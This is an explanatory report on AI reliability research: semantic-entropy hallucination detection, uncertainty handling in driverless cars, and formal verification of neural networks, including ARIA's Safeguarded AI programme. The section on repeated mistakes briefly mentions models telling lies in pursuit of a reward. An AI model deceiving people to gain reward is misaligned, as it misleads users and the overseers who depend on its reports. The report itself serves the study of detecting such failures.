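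Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of openly available models with up to 30 billion weights. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a passage the model could read. For the trivia questions, ten samples contained 1.9 distinct meanings on average when the model's answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Using only the number of distinct meanings as the uncertainty score gave 0.79 on trivia, which suggests that much of the benefit there comes from grouping the samples by meaning.

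Semantic entropy does not fit neatly into the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It is meant to detect a lack of knowledge, which is epistemic. But it uses only one set of weights, so it cannot measure disagreement between different sets, and *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classes it as aleatoric. Semantic entropy can also be high when the model does not lack knowledge, because a question such as "Name a French city" has many correct answers and the model will vary among them.

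### The *Nature* study

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) published the best-known test, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, in *Nature*. They set out to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes give the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, even when the instructions are identical.

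They used six models: LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which cover trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), Google searches (NQ-Open) and school mathematics (SVAMP). They sampled ten answers to each question. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

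| Method | How it scores an answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over the meanings of the samples | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Shows the model its own samples and asks whether its main answer is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Entropy over the wordings of the samples | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal numbers to predict whether it is right | 0.687 |

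The lead is large, and semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. But a score of 0.79 means that in about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one looks less certain. All six models date from 2023, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the ranking could be different for current systems.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that confabulations are a principal category of error because embedding regression, which can also detect other kinds of mistake, did worse than their method for detecting confabulations. This is suggestive at best. Their embedding regression classifier was simple and learned from 400 examples per dataset, so it may just have been a poor detector. They also withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. Confabulations could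 therefore make up quite a different share of errors in ordinary use.

To test semantic entropy on longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but are not widely covered online. They extracted 150 factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Semantic entropy detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true. It also did better than a version of P(True), except that P(True) did slightly better once the system discarded the most doubtful fifth of the claims.

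The grouping step can go wrong too. When asked for the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, the model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method counted two meanings and raised a false alarm.

### Mistakes that a model repeats

If a model answers "Lyon" ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is zero, even if that answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover errors a model learned from bad data, systematic failures of reasoning, or lies told in pursuit of a reward, which are the subject of separate research on lie detection.

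Later studies suggest that repeated mistakes are common enough to matter. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from LLaMA 3 with 8 billion weights. For about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, all ten answers were identical. In other cases, the answers may have differed in wording but meant the same thing, so the share with zero semantic entropy was probably higher. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that, on questions to which the models knew the answer, between 10% and 40% of hallucinations exceeded its threshold for certainty. In *HACK* (2025), Mistral models made more of these confident errors when the researchers halved the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Kuhn and colleagues had found that the same lower temperature worked best for semantic entropy, so a setting that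 improves the average score can still cause semantic entropy to miss more repeated mistakes.

The measured size of the problem also depends on how many answers researchers sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all mean the same thing. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time. All 15 samples will agree in about 46% of tests, but if researchers draw only ten, all ten will agree in about 60%. Some errors counted as self-consistent are therefore arbitrary errors that didn't vary in a small sample. More samples would expose these errors, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

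Rephrasing the question may help with some of these. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear under an equivalent phrasing from errors that recur whatever the phrasing. If some phrasing produces the right answer, the model had the knowledge but the original wording failed to bring it out. The paper uses "confabulation" for the errors that recur, which is nearly the opposite of the term's meaning in the *Nature* study.

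The diversity-oriented study proposes a more drastic remedy, which is to train models to prefer varied sets of answers to repetitive ones so that their uncertainty becomes visible. That could work when a model is unsure but keeps giving the same answer. It is less promising for common misconceptions, because a model that learned a falsehood from thousands of documents is not uncertain about it.

### Cheaper ways to measure it

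Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, estimate that the sampling needed for semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as an ordinary answer. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces this with a Bayesian estimate of the entropy that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

Kossen, Gal and colleagues built a detector that needs repeated sampling only during training. It is a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's hidden states (the internal numbers it computes while processing text). For each training question, they sample ten answers, compute the semantic entropy and label it high or low. The probe learns to predict that label from the hidden state of a single answer. Because the labels come from semantic entropy, nobody has to supply the correct answers. A version that uses the hidden state from before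 the model writes its first word does almost as well, so a system could decline a question without starting to answer it.

To check that the probe detected uncertainty, the researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 a passage containing the answer alongside each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training data included no questions with passages.

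Kossen and colleagues also trained probes directly on whether answers were right. The two kinds of probe did about equally well on familiar tasks, but on tasks that neither had trained on, the semantic entropy probes scored higher by 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC, depending on the model and answer length. Full sampling still did better than either probe. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which users of commercial systems rarely have. And because semantic entropy probes are trained to predict semantic entropy, they should be just as unable to detect a mistake that the model always makes.

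### Models that reason in steps

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Sampling such a model ten times produces ten chains, and it is no longer obvious what to compare.

The simplest choice is to ignore the reasoning and compute entropy over the final answers. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) does this to choose training examples. When most of the reasoning chains for an unlabelled question reach the same answer, its method trains the model further on that answer and one of the chains that led to it. If a model reaches the same wrong answer every time, the method will select that answer and train the model to give it again.

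*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) uses semantic entropy as one of its hallucination detectors for reasoning models. It tests each claim with several adversarial prompts and averages the entropy over them, which may catch an answer that is stable under only one wording. It uses a separate set of examples to choose the level of entropy that counts as a hallucination. Semantic entropy is often attractive because it requires no labelled answers, but a yes-or-no detector needs a cut-off, and choosing it well takes labelled examples.

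*Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (2025) computes semantic entropy for every pair of steps in a chain of thought (45 pairs for ten steps) and compares the resulting grid with that of a reference chain. A user with a new question usually has no reference chain.

One method that needs no reference tracks the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities from step to step. High entropy in a step might mean that the model is confused or that it is usefully exploring alternatives, while low entropy might mean that it has found the right approach or committed too early to a wrong one. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) therefore considers the pattern across steps rather than the level alone. It hypothesizes that in good reasoning, uncertainty changes smoothly and resolves in an orderly way as the steps go on.

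## What did work on driverless cars teach?

Driverless cars gave Yarin Gal and his colleagues a concrete safety problem several years before language models did. A car that misjudges a scene can kill someone within seconds, so researchers had to work out both how to measure the car's uncertainty and how the car should respond to it. Their methods made simulated cars more successful on unfamiliar roads, but were much worse at detecting that real traffic data came from a new city.

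### Doubt lost along the chain

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017), written when all of them were still at Cambridge, describes how mistakes spread through a driverless car's software. That software was typically a chain of three components: perception works out what is around the car, prediction estimates where those things will go, and planning decides how to steer and brake. The chain can fail even when each component is fairly reliable, because each one uses the previous one's output as if it were correct. In the fatal trailer crash that Gal cited in his thesis, a mistake in perception carried through to planning.

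Suppose a car's perception system gives a 60% chance that a shape at the kerb is a pedestrian and a 40% chance that it is a bin. If it is a pedestrian, the prediction system gives a 30% chance that she steps into the road. If each system passes on only its best guess, perception outputs "pedestrian", prediction outputs "stays on the kerb", and the car carries on at full speed. If they pass on probabilities instead, the braking system receives a 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% chance of a person in the road. If hitting her is a thousand times worse than slowing down for nothing, the car should slow down whenever that chance is above 0.1%. Each best guess is reasonable, but passing on only the best guesses leaves out a risk large enough to justify braking.

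McAllister and colleagues wanted every component of a driverless car's software to be a Bayesian neural network that receives and passes on uncertainty. In their example, an oncoming car is about to turn across the road and the perception system misses its indicator. They knew of no earlier work on predicting a scene from uncertain inputs, and the calculation has to be fast. If its sensors reach about 100 metres, a car travelling at 30 metres per second can predict only about 3.3 seconds ahead. They pointed out that a planner can't aim only to minimise the chance of a collision, because then the car would never move.

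This is a strong argument against passing on only best guesses, but the paper doesn't test a complete chain. The argument also depends on the perception system estimating its uncertainty accurately. If the system assigns a 99.99% probability to the kerb being empty when a pedestrian is standing there, passing on that number won't protect the pedestrian.

### Roundabouts and hills

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built a planner that uses its doubts to choose a path. The group included Gal and researchers at Berkeley. They trained several networks separately on examples of expert driving, so that each network q could score any path by how likely an expert would be to take it. In one version, the car chooses the path whose worst score is best:

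chosen path = the path y that maximises the lowest of log q₁(y), log q₂(y), …, log q_K(y)

For example, suppose a car that has never seen a roundabout can either drive straight over the island or go around it, and three networks score the two paths as follows:

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the island | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Around it | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A car with only the first or second network would drive over the island. The cautious planner compares 0.01 with 0.3 and goes around. A second version, which averages the logarithms of the scores, also goes around because a single very low score sharply lowers the average. Both versions work only if at least one network detects the danger.

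Filos and colleagues tested the planner in CARLA, a driving simulator. The networks learned from the simulator's autopilot in one town and then drove in 27 new scenes, with ten attempts at each. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

| Scenes | Number of scenes | One network | Several, average score | Several, worst score |
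|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 7 | 74 | 84 | 87 |
| Busy town | 11 | 47 | 65 | 63 |
| Hills | 4 | 70 | 98 | 88 |
| Roundabouts | 5 | 20 | 38 | 42 |

The single network is the same kind of model, so the gains come from using several networks. Some of these gains are uncertain. On unusual turns, the reported standard errors are 11 to 14 percentage points, about as large as the gain. The improvement on roundabouts is clearer, but the car still failed more than half the time. In the busy town, a rival system that received the simulator's true state instead of sensor readings did slightly better, at 65.5% against 64.5%.

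The single-network method had succeeded almost every time on an existing CARLA benchmark, where cars trained in one town and drove in another. The cars had trained on the kinds of traffic situation they would meet in the test, so a near-perfect score was little evidence of how the method would handle roundabouts.

Disagreement among the networks also gave useful warning of crashes, while the single network's own score did not. Filos and colleagues found this by collecting 50 scenes that ended in a crash for each method and looking at the uncertainty four seconds before impact. They then built a version that prompts a human driver to take over when disagreement passes a threshold, and learns from what the driver does. Its success rate rose as it received more demonstrations, although the simulator's autopilot stood in for the human in these tests. The researchers warned that a car that keeps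 learning in this way may forget what it learned earlier.

### Moscow, Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) studied the problem in real traffic. Its benchmark includes 600,000 ten-second driving scenes from the test fleet of Yandex, a Russian technology company. A model sees the first five seconds of a scene and must predict where nearby vehicles will go in the next five. The researchers trained models on scenes from Moscow without rain or snow, then tested them on similar Moscow scenes and on scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan, some of them in wet or snowy weather.

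Malinin and colleagues adapted the method of Filos and colleagues to this task. With five networks, the average distance between the predicted and actual paths was 26% greater in the new cities. But the uncertainty score hardly distinguished the new cities from Moscow. Its AUROC was 0.52, where guessing would get 0.5, and no version they tried scored above 0.53.

The same score was much better at finding bad predictions. If a perfect adviser corrected predictions one at a time in random order, the remaining error, averaged over the whole process, would be half the initial error, or about 0.54 here. Correcting the most uncertain predictions first reduced that average to 0.26.

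Malinin and colleagues suggest that the score failed to detect new cities because traffic is hard to predict everywhere. A driver who doesn't signal at a junction makes prediction uncertain in Moscow too. The score partly succeeds at identifying predictions that are likely to be wrong, which is mostly what a passenger needs. It was nearly useless for measuring how far a city differs from the training data, which a company needs to know when deciding whether its cars are ready for Tel Aviv. Researchers are still working on this problem, and *Forecasting the Past* (2026) uses the Shifts driving data to test a new detector.

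### Three companies

Oxa, which has its roots in the Oxford Robotics Institute, is the one that still builds a complete self-driving system. Founded in 2014 as Oxbotica, it was the first company to test self-driving cars on British roads, according to finanzen.at's *Investment in autonomes Fahren* (2026). It now concentrates on industrial vehicles for places such as factories, ports and mines. Its founder Paul Newman gave commercial reasons for the change, saying that self-driving passenger cars would need tens of billions in investment under uncertain regulation. In March 2026 Oxa raised $103 million, including $50 million from the British government's National Wealth Fund, according to the fund's *Oxa Raises $103m in Series D First Close* (2026). Its latest annual loss was £68.9 million on turnover of £3.1 million, according to City AM's *Autonomous vehicle firm Oxa taps BP, Nvidia in $103m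 funding round*.

Shimon Whiteson, a professor of computer science at Oxford, founded Latent Logic with João Messias in 2017. The company used imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy recorded behaviour, to simulate realistic motorists, cyclists and pedestrians for training driverless cars. Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced in December 2019 that it was buying Latent Logic. The Oxford office was to become Waymo's first European engineering hub, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo acquires AI-powered simulation startup Latent Logic* (2019). Whiteson's University of Oxford page lists him as a professor there and a senior researcher at Waymo UK.

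Philip Torr worked with the third company, Five, which was founded in 2016 and based in Cambridge. It developed expertise in machine learning and safety assurance, and later concentrated on cloud-based development tools, according to The Engineer's *Bosch acquires Five to lead automated driving software*. In April 2022, the German engineering company Bosch agreed to buy Five. *Bosch Acquires Self-Driving Company Five AI* (Hope, 2022) reported that Five's 140 employees would join Bosch.

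All three ended up working on a narrower problem than making a car that can drive itself anywhere. Oxa chose places where traffic is easier to control, while the other two worked on tools for developing and testing cars.

### How to argue that a car is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a driverless tug that pulls luggage carts around an airport, the developer first writes down the operating conditions, such as private roads, a low speed limit, trained staff in bright jackets and no snow. She then lists the hazards, such as a worker stepping out from behind a parked lorry, and says what should prevent each one from causing harm.

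Simulation can test that hazard thousands of times, with the worker at different distances and speeds, without endangering anyone. The results are reliable only if the simulated workers behave like real ones, so Latent Logic's product was valuable. Driving on the real site then shows whether the simulator's predictions were right and may reveal hazards that nobody listed. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019) concerns another kind of evidence, statistical guarantees for a Bayesian neural network controller.

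Why not just drive the car for a long time and count the crashes? For rare events, it takes too many miles. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles, which is roughly the American rate. If fatal crashes happen independently at rate r per mile, then:

probability of no fatal crash in n miles = e^(−rn)

A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 37% chance of completing 100 million miles without a fatal crash. That chance falls to 5% at about 300 million miles, which a fleet of 50 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 120 years to cover. If one fatal crash happened along the way, the fleet would need about 474 million miles to provide equally strong evidence of safety. The developer would also change the software many times in those years, and every change weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

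Test miles provide much better evidence about common events. If human drivers have a minor collision every 500,000 miles, 1.5 million miles without one would support the same conclusion. Developers can also count near misses, but then they have to assume that a car with fewer near misses will have fewer deaths.

Wayve, a London company, is building part of its safety case on public roads. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, was one of McAllister's co-authors in 2017 and co-founded the company that year. *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London* (Ziady, 2026) reported that the service would start with "dozens, not hundreds" of cars, supervised by trained Uber drivers. Wayve's vice president of operations, Kaity Fischer, said these rides would help "build a safety case" for removing the drivers. The rides can show how often a person has to intervene. But a record without crashes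 would depend on the supervisor as well as the car, and a fleet that small would provide little evidence about the risk of deaths.

In September 2026 the cars still had supervisors in them. According to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026), the cars have private hire licences, which legally require a human driver. In May Britain had created a permit for driverless services, but nobody had used it.

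Companies also disagree about what kind of system a safety case can support. Wayve uses end-to-end learning, in which one system learns to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. McAllister and colleagues had favoured training all the components together, because a perception component trained alone might give as much weight to the clouds as to the car in front. They also wanted each component to produce outputs that people could inspect. In TimesLIVE's *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers* (2026), Waymo says it uses end-to-end models too, but they "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale" without rules and maps. Wayve's engineers reply that rules become brittle in situations that the people who wrote them didn't foresee.

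Both companies are defending the products they sell, but both could be right. Checking a written rule against a listed hazard is easier than finding out why a neural network braked, but the rule may not help with a hazard that isn't on the list. Waymo's position is more convincing about what a company can demonstrate, and Wayve's about how a car might cope with surprises.

### From cars to general AI systems

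Some of these lessons apply directly to language models. An AI agent that searches the web, summarises what it finds and then makes a payment is also a chain, and a summary that leaves out the doubts in its sources can cause the same problem as the pedestrian "staying on the kerb". Asking a human for help should often be easier for such an agent, because a payment can usually wait a few hours, while a car may have only four seconds.

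Detecting unfamiliar inputs may also be easier in text. Shifts includes a translation task, in which models trained on standard English–Russian data translated news articles and Reddit posts. Translation quality fell sharply on the Reddit posts, but the models' uncertainty distinguished the two sources with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.52 for the new cities. But slang is a fairly obvious difference, and a harmful request in formal English might not look unusual.

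The safety case is harder to transfer to a general chatbot because it starts from written operating conditions. The airport can keep its tug off public roads and stop it when it snows, but a chatbot's developer can't list the situations the model will meet. People use the same model for homework, medical questions and computer code, and some will attack it.

A general model can still have a narrow use. A hospital that uses one only to turn dictated notes into letters could describe its operating conditions almost as well as the airport can, and test the model within them. A company that offers the same model to everyone would need a different argument, for example that the model is incapable of serious harm or that its safeguards work even on requests nobody anticipated.

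## Can a neural network be proved safe?

Researchers can prove that a neural network is safe if they first state exactly which inputs the proof covers and which outputs count as safe. The proof may take minutes for a small network, but researchers have to accept looser results for larger ones. If the network controls something, such as a car, they also need a mathematical model of its surroundings, and the proof doesn't cover anything the model leaves out.

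### What a proof covers

A proof about a network f concerns a set T of inputs and a set S of allowed outputs:

for every x in T, f(x) is in S

For a certificate against adversarial examples, T contains every permitted version of a photograph and S contains every output that keeps the original label. For a network that steers a vehicle, T might contain the situations in which an obstacle is close, and S every action except the one that would hit it. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) argues that a verdict of only "safe" or "unsafe" is too crude, because some unsafe actions are marginally unsafe and others are disastrous.

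Choosing T and S to match what people mean by safety is hard. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) that image recognition has no formal specification, because a network should give the label a person would give, and nobody can write that down as a formula. So they settled for proving that the label doesn't change within a region around one photograph. The user has to choose a region small enough that people would give every image in it the same label.

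### Searching the region

Huang and colleagues, all then at Oxford, built a tool called DLV that searches such a region for adversarial examples. It works through the network layer by layer:

1. Select some of the numbers that the network computes in one layer for the photograph, and decide how far each may move.
2. Change them up or down in fixed steps, and look for a combination that changes the label. A program called Z3, which determines whether any values satisfy a set of constraints, does this search.
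3. If no combination changes the label, work out the corresponding region in the next layer and search again with finer steps.
4. If a combination does change the label, convert it back into an image that a person can inspect.

The size of the steps matters. In one toy example, a network labels points as above or below a curve. DLV checked the centre of a square and eight points around it, and the network gave all nine the same label, although it labelled some other points in the square differently. DLV found one of those points when it searched the next layer.

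Huang and colleagues proved that the search will find an adversarial example if one exists, as long as the steps are small enough that it cannot miss a change of label between neighbouring points. Confirming that the steps are small enough takes too much computation for a deep network, so DLV uses approximations. It also changes only some of a layer's numbers.

| What the network classifies | Weights | Most numbers changed | Result |
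|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 600,810 | 150 of 21,632 | A new label for most images within 100 changes |
| Small colour photographs | 1,250,858 | 500 | Adversarial examples in seconds to 20 minutes |
| Large colour photographs | 138,357,544 | 20,000 of 3,211,264 | One street sign became a "bird house" after 6,346 changes, another kept its label |

For the street sign that kept its label, DLV had changed only 0.6% of the layer's numbers, so its search, though thorough, did not prove that the region is safe. The failures are much firmer evidence, because anyone can run the altered image through the network and see the wrong label. On German traffic signs, DLV took about 20 minutes to alter a stop sign so that the network labelled it a speed limit of 30. Within seconds, it altered a speed limit of 80 so that the network labelled it a limit of 30 with 99% confidence.

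### Why exact proofs become impractical

Many networks consist mostly of units called ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise (the unit is "off"). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But n units have up to 2^n patterns, or about 10^90 for 300 units.

An exact method can rule out most of these patterns without checking them one at a time, and Huang and colleagues mention one that worked on networks with 300 ReLUs. Their own digit network has 630,016 ReLUs. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this explosive growth in the worst case. A proof for one large network may still be quick, but there is no general reason to expect it.

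### Bounds instead of search

Interval bound propagation avoids the explosion by giving up exactness. It starts with a range for each input and computes, one layer at a time, a range that contains every value each unit could have. If the ranges for the final layer lie inside S, the network is safe. This takes only a few times as long as running the network.

Suppose a network takes one input x between 0 and 1 and computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. Interval bound propagation calculates that each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't track that the two are always equal. It therefore allows for one being 0 while the other is 1, and concludes that the output lies between −1 and 1. This bound is sound, because the true output never falls outside it, but it is loose. If S, the set of safe outputs, is the range from −0.5 to 0.5, the method fails to prove that the network is safe,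 although the true output, 0, is in S.

Engineers can tighten the bound by splitting the input range. The output bound is −0.5 to 0.5 both when x lies between 0 and 0.5 and when x lies between 0.5 and 1. Together, these two bounds prove the property. But an image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and halving the range of every pixel produces about 10^236 boxes to check.

Linear bound propagation describes each unit by straight-line formulas instead of just a range. In the example, both ReLUs equal x whenever x is between 0 and 1, so they cancel and the bound is exactly 0. The bounds are usually looser than this. When a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, the method has to enclose a bent line between two straight ones, and the gap between them adds slack at every layer.

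A proof can therefore fail either because the network is unsafe or because the bounds are too loose. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes the most common result, can certify larger classifiers, but there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

### The probability that a network is safe

A Bayesian neural network amounts to a huge collection of ordinary networks, some of which may be safe on a set of inputs and others not. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define its safety as the share of the collection that passes:

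P_safe(T, S) = the probability that weights w drawn from the posterior satisfy "for every x in T, f(x, w) is in S"

This is a demanding definition, because a single bad input in T is enough to disqualify a set of weights. Wicker and colleagues, who included Kwiatkowska, compute a number that P_safe can't be lower than:

1. Draw one set of weights from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by letting every weight move up or down by a small margin.
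3. Use interval or linear bounds to check every network in the box on every input in T at once.
4. Keep the box if it passes, and repeat with new draws.
5. Merge any boxes that overlap, then add up the posterior probability inside them.

For example, suppose a network has a single weight, f(x, w) = w × x, where x lies between 0 and 1 and the output must stay between 0 and 1.2. If the posterior for w is a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the network is safe whenever w is between 0 and 1.2, which has a probability of 97.7%. A box from 0.9 to 1.1 passes the check and proves that P_safe is at least 68%. A box from 0.8 to 1.2 raises this bound to 95%. The bound is still below 97.7% because the method hasn't covered all the safe weights.

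With many weights, a box has to be very wide to contain most of the probability. If it contains 99.9999% of the probability for each of a million independent weights, it contains only 37% for all of them together. But wider boxes give looser bounds and are more likely to fail the check.

Wicker and colleagues tested the method on a network that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. The network has one hidden layer of 512 units and takes four numbers as input, including the vertical distance between the two planes. One property required it to recommend a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute throughout certain input regions. With interval bounds, the method took 136 seconds to show that at least 97.4% of the posterior satisfies this property. Linear bounds raised the figure to 98.0% but took 723 seconds. These figures cover only a few selected regions and don't show that the whole system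 is reliable, since the network got 91% of its test cases right.

The networks for handwritten digits had up to two hidden layers of 512 units and almost a million parameters. For the largest network, the proved bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 random draws. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, P_safe was above 90% on more than half of 100 test images.

The permitted changes were tiny, though. In the networks with two hidden layers, each pixel could change by at most 0.001. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as is usual for this dataset, one brightness step in an ordinary digital image is about 0.004, so the region would contain no other ordinary image of the digit. In the networks with one hidden layer, the limit was 0.025, or about six steps. These experiments show that the calculation works on networks of this size, but they provide very little protection against an attacker.

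The guarantee also concerns an approximate posterior, in which each weight has its own bell curve. If the approximation is poor, the bound is still correct for the approximate posterior but may not hold for the true one.

### Systems that act repeatedly

A network that controls a vehicle makes many decisions, and each affects the next input. Wicker, Kwiatkowska, Abate and others studied this problem in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023). "Reach-avoid" means reaching a goal without entering a dangerous state on the way.

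If the system has a limited number of states, Parker's program PRISM can calculate the probability directly. For a car waiting at a red light, suppose that each second there is a 10% chance that the light turns green and a 0.1% chance that the car misreads it and enters the junction. Otherwise the car keeps waiting. If p is the chance that it ever enters on red, then:

p = 0.001 + 0.899 × p, so p = 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1%

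PRISM solves equations like this for every state in the model. Here, a small risk each second adds up to a risk of one in a hundred at each red light, which is easy to miss without the calculation. But the number of states grows very quickly. A model that records the position, speed and direction of three cars, with 100 possible values for each, has 10^18 states.

A certificate can avoid listing the states. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V to every state. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. It works like height in a bowl. If a ball always rolls downhill and the bowl has only one lowest point, nobody has to trace every path to know where the ball will settle. (When time moves in steps, V also has to fall fast enough that it can't level off above zero.)

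In a system with randomness, V may sometimes rise by bad luck. A supermartingale certificate requires only that it falls on average. If V is never negative, and its expected value falls by at least e at every step until the system reaches the goal, then:

expected number of steps to the goal ≤ V(start) / e

This bound holds because V starts at V(start) and is never negative. If the system took more steps on average, the expected value of V would have to drop below zero.

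Suppose a delivery robot is 10 metres from a door. At each step it has a 75% chance of moving a metre forward and a 25% chance of slipping a metre back. Its distance to the door, V, falls by an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 metres per step, so the robot needs at most 10/0.5 = 20 steps on average. A trip may take longer, but the chance that it takes 200 steps or more is at most 20/200, or 10%.

This certificate doesn't rule out the robot hitting someone on the way. To bound that risk, engineers need a different V, which is at least 1 in every dangerous state and never rises on average. The chance of ever reaching a dangerous state is then at most V(start). If V(start) is 0.01, the risk is at most 1%, however long the robot runs.

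### A learner and a checker

An engineer can write down V for a simple system. For a complicated one, Abate, Daniele Ahmed, Mirco Giacobbe and Andrea Peruffo proposed training a neural network to learn it in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2021). A learner finds a V that works on a sample of states, and a checker then tries to prove that it works on all of them. If the checker finds a state where V fails, it adds that state to the sample and the learner tries again.

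For example, let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane and y its sideways drift, and suppose that at each step:

new x = 0.5x + y, and new y = 0.5y

The learner starts with the states (1, 0) and (2, 1) and proposes V = x² + y². In the first state V falls from 1 to 0.25, and in the second from 5 to 4.25. The checker finds that the proposal fails at (0, 1), where the car is in the centre of the lane but drifting. The next state is (1, 0.5), and V rises from 1 to 1.25.

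With that state in its sample, the learner gives drift more weight and proposes V = x² + 4y². The fall in V at each step is now:

0.75x² − xy + 2y² = 0.75(x − ⅔y)² + (5/3)y²

Both terms on the right are squares with positive coefficients, so V decreases at every state except the target. The checker has proved this for infinitely many states, although the learner used only three.

Nobody has to trust the learner, because the checker rejects a bad proposal wherever it came from. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann bases a broader plan on this, in which AI systems would do the hard work of finding certificates and a small, trusted program would do the much easier work of checking them. However, the loop may never find a certificate even if one exists, and checking a large neural network again raises the problem of 2^n patterns.

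### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Abate, his former co-author Joar Skalse, David Dalrymple, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and 13 others proposed extending this kind of guarantee to much more powerful systems. They call for a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. In the robot example, the world model is the 75% chance of moving forward, the specification might be "arrives within 20 steps on average", and V supplies the proof.

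*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that safety-critical systems and critical infrastructure already have to meet high standards, and argues that AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous if they fail. It concludes that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. This is a good argument for strict standards, but it doesn't show that mathematical guarantees can meet them for advanced AI. The paper claims only that its research programme could plausibly produce such guarantees.

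The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research, has put £59 million into the idea. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and will end in late 2027. The plan was to build an AI "gatekeeper" that would let another AI run something like a power grid only if there was a proof of safety.

Oxford researchers have led at least five of the projects. The table draws on the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the project statuses in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* in August 2026, and ARIA's later statement about its application projects.

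| Led by | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Abate | Certifying AI agents that act in the world | Active |
| Sam Staton | Mathematical foundations of probability for safe AI | Active |
| Nobuko Yoshida | Specifying how autonomous processes communicate | Closed |
| Nobuko Yoshida and David Parker | Using PRISM to check AI that analyses business processes | To run to its scheduled end |
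| Thomas Morstyn and Jakob Foerster | Coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid | To run to its scheduled end |

The grid project shows why industry might want such guarantees. Britain's grid will have to coordinate millions of small devices, too many for traditional central control. Reinforcement learning could let each device make its own decisions, but according to the University of Oxford, grid operators haven't adopted it because it lacks safety guarantees.

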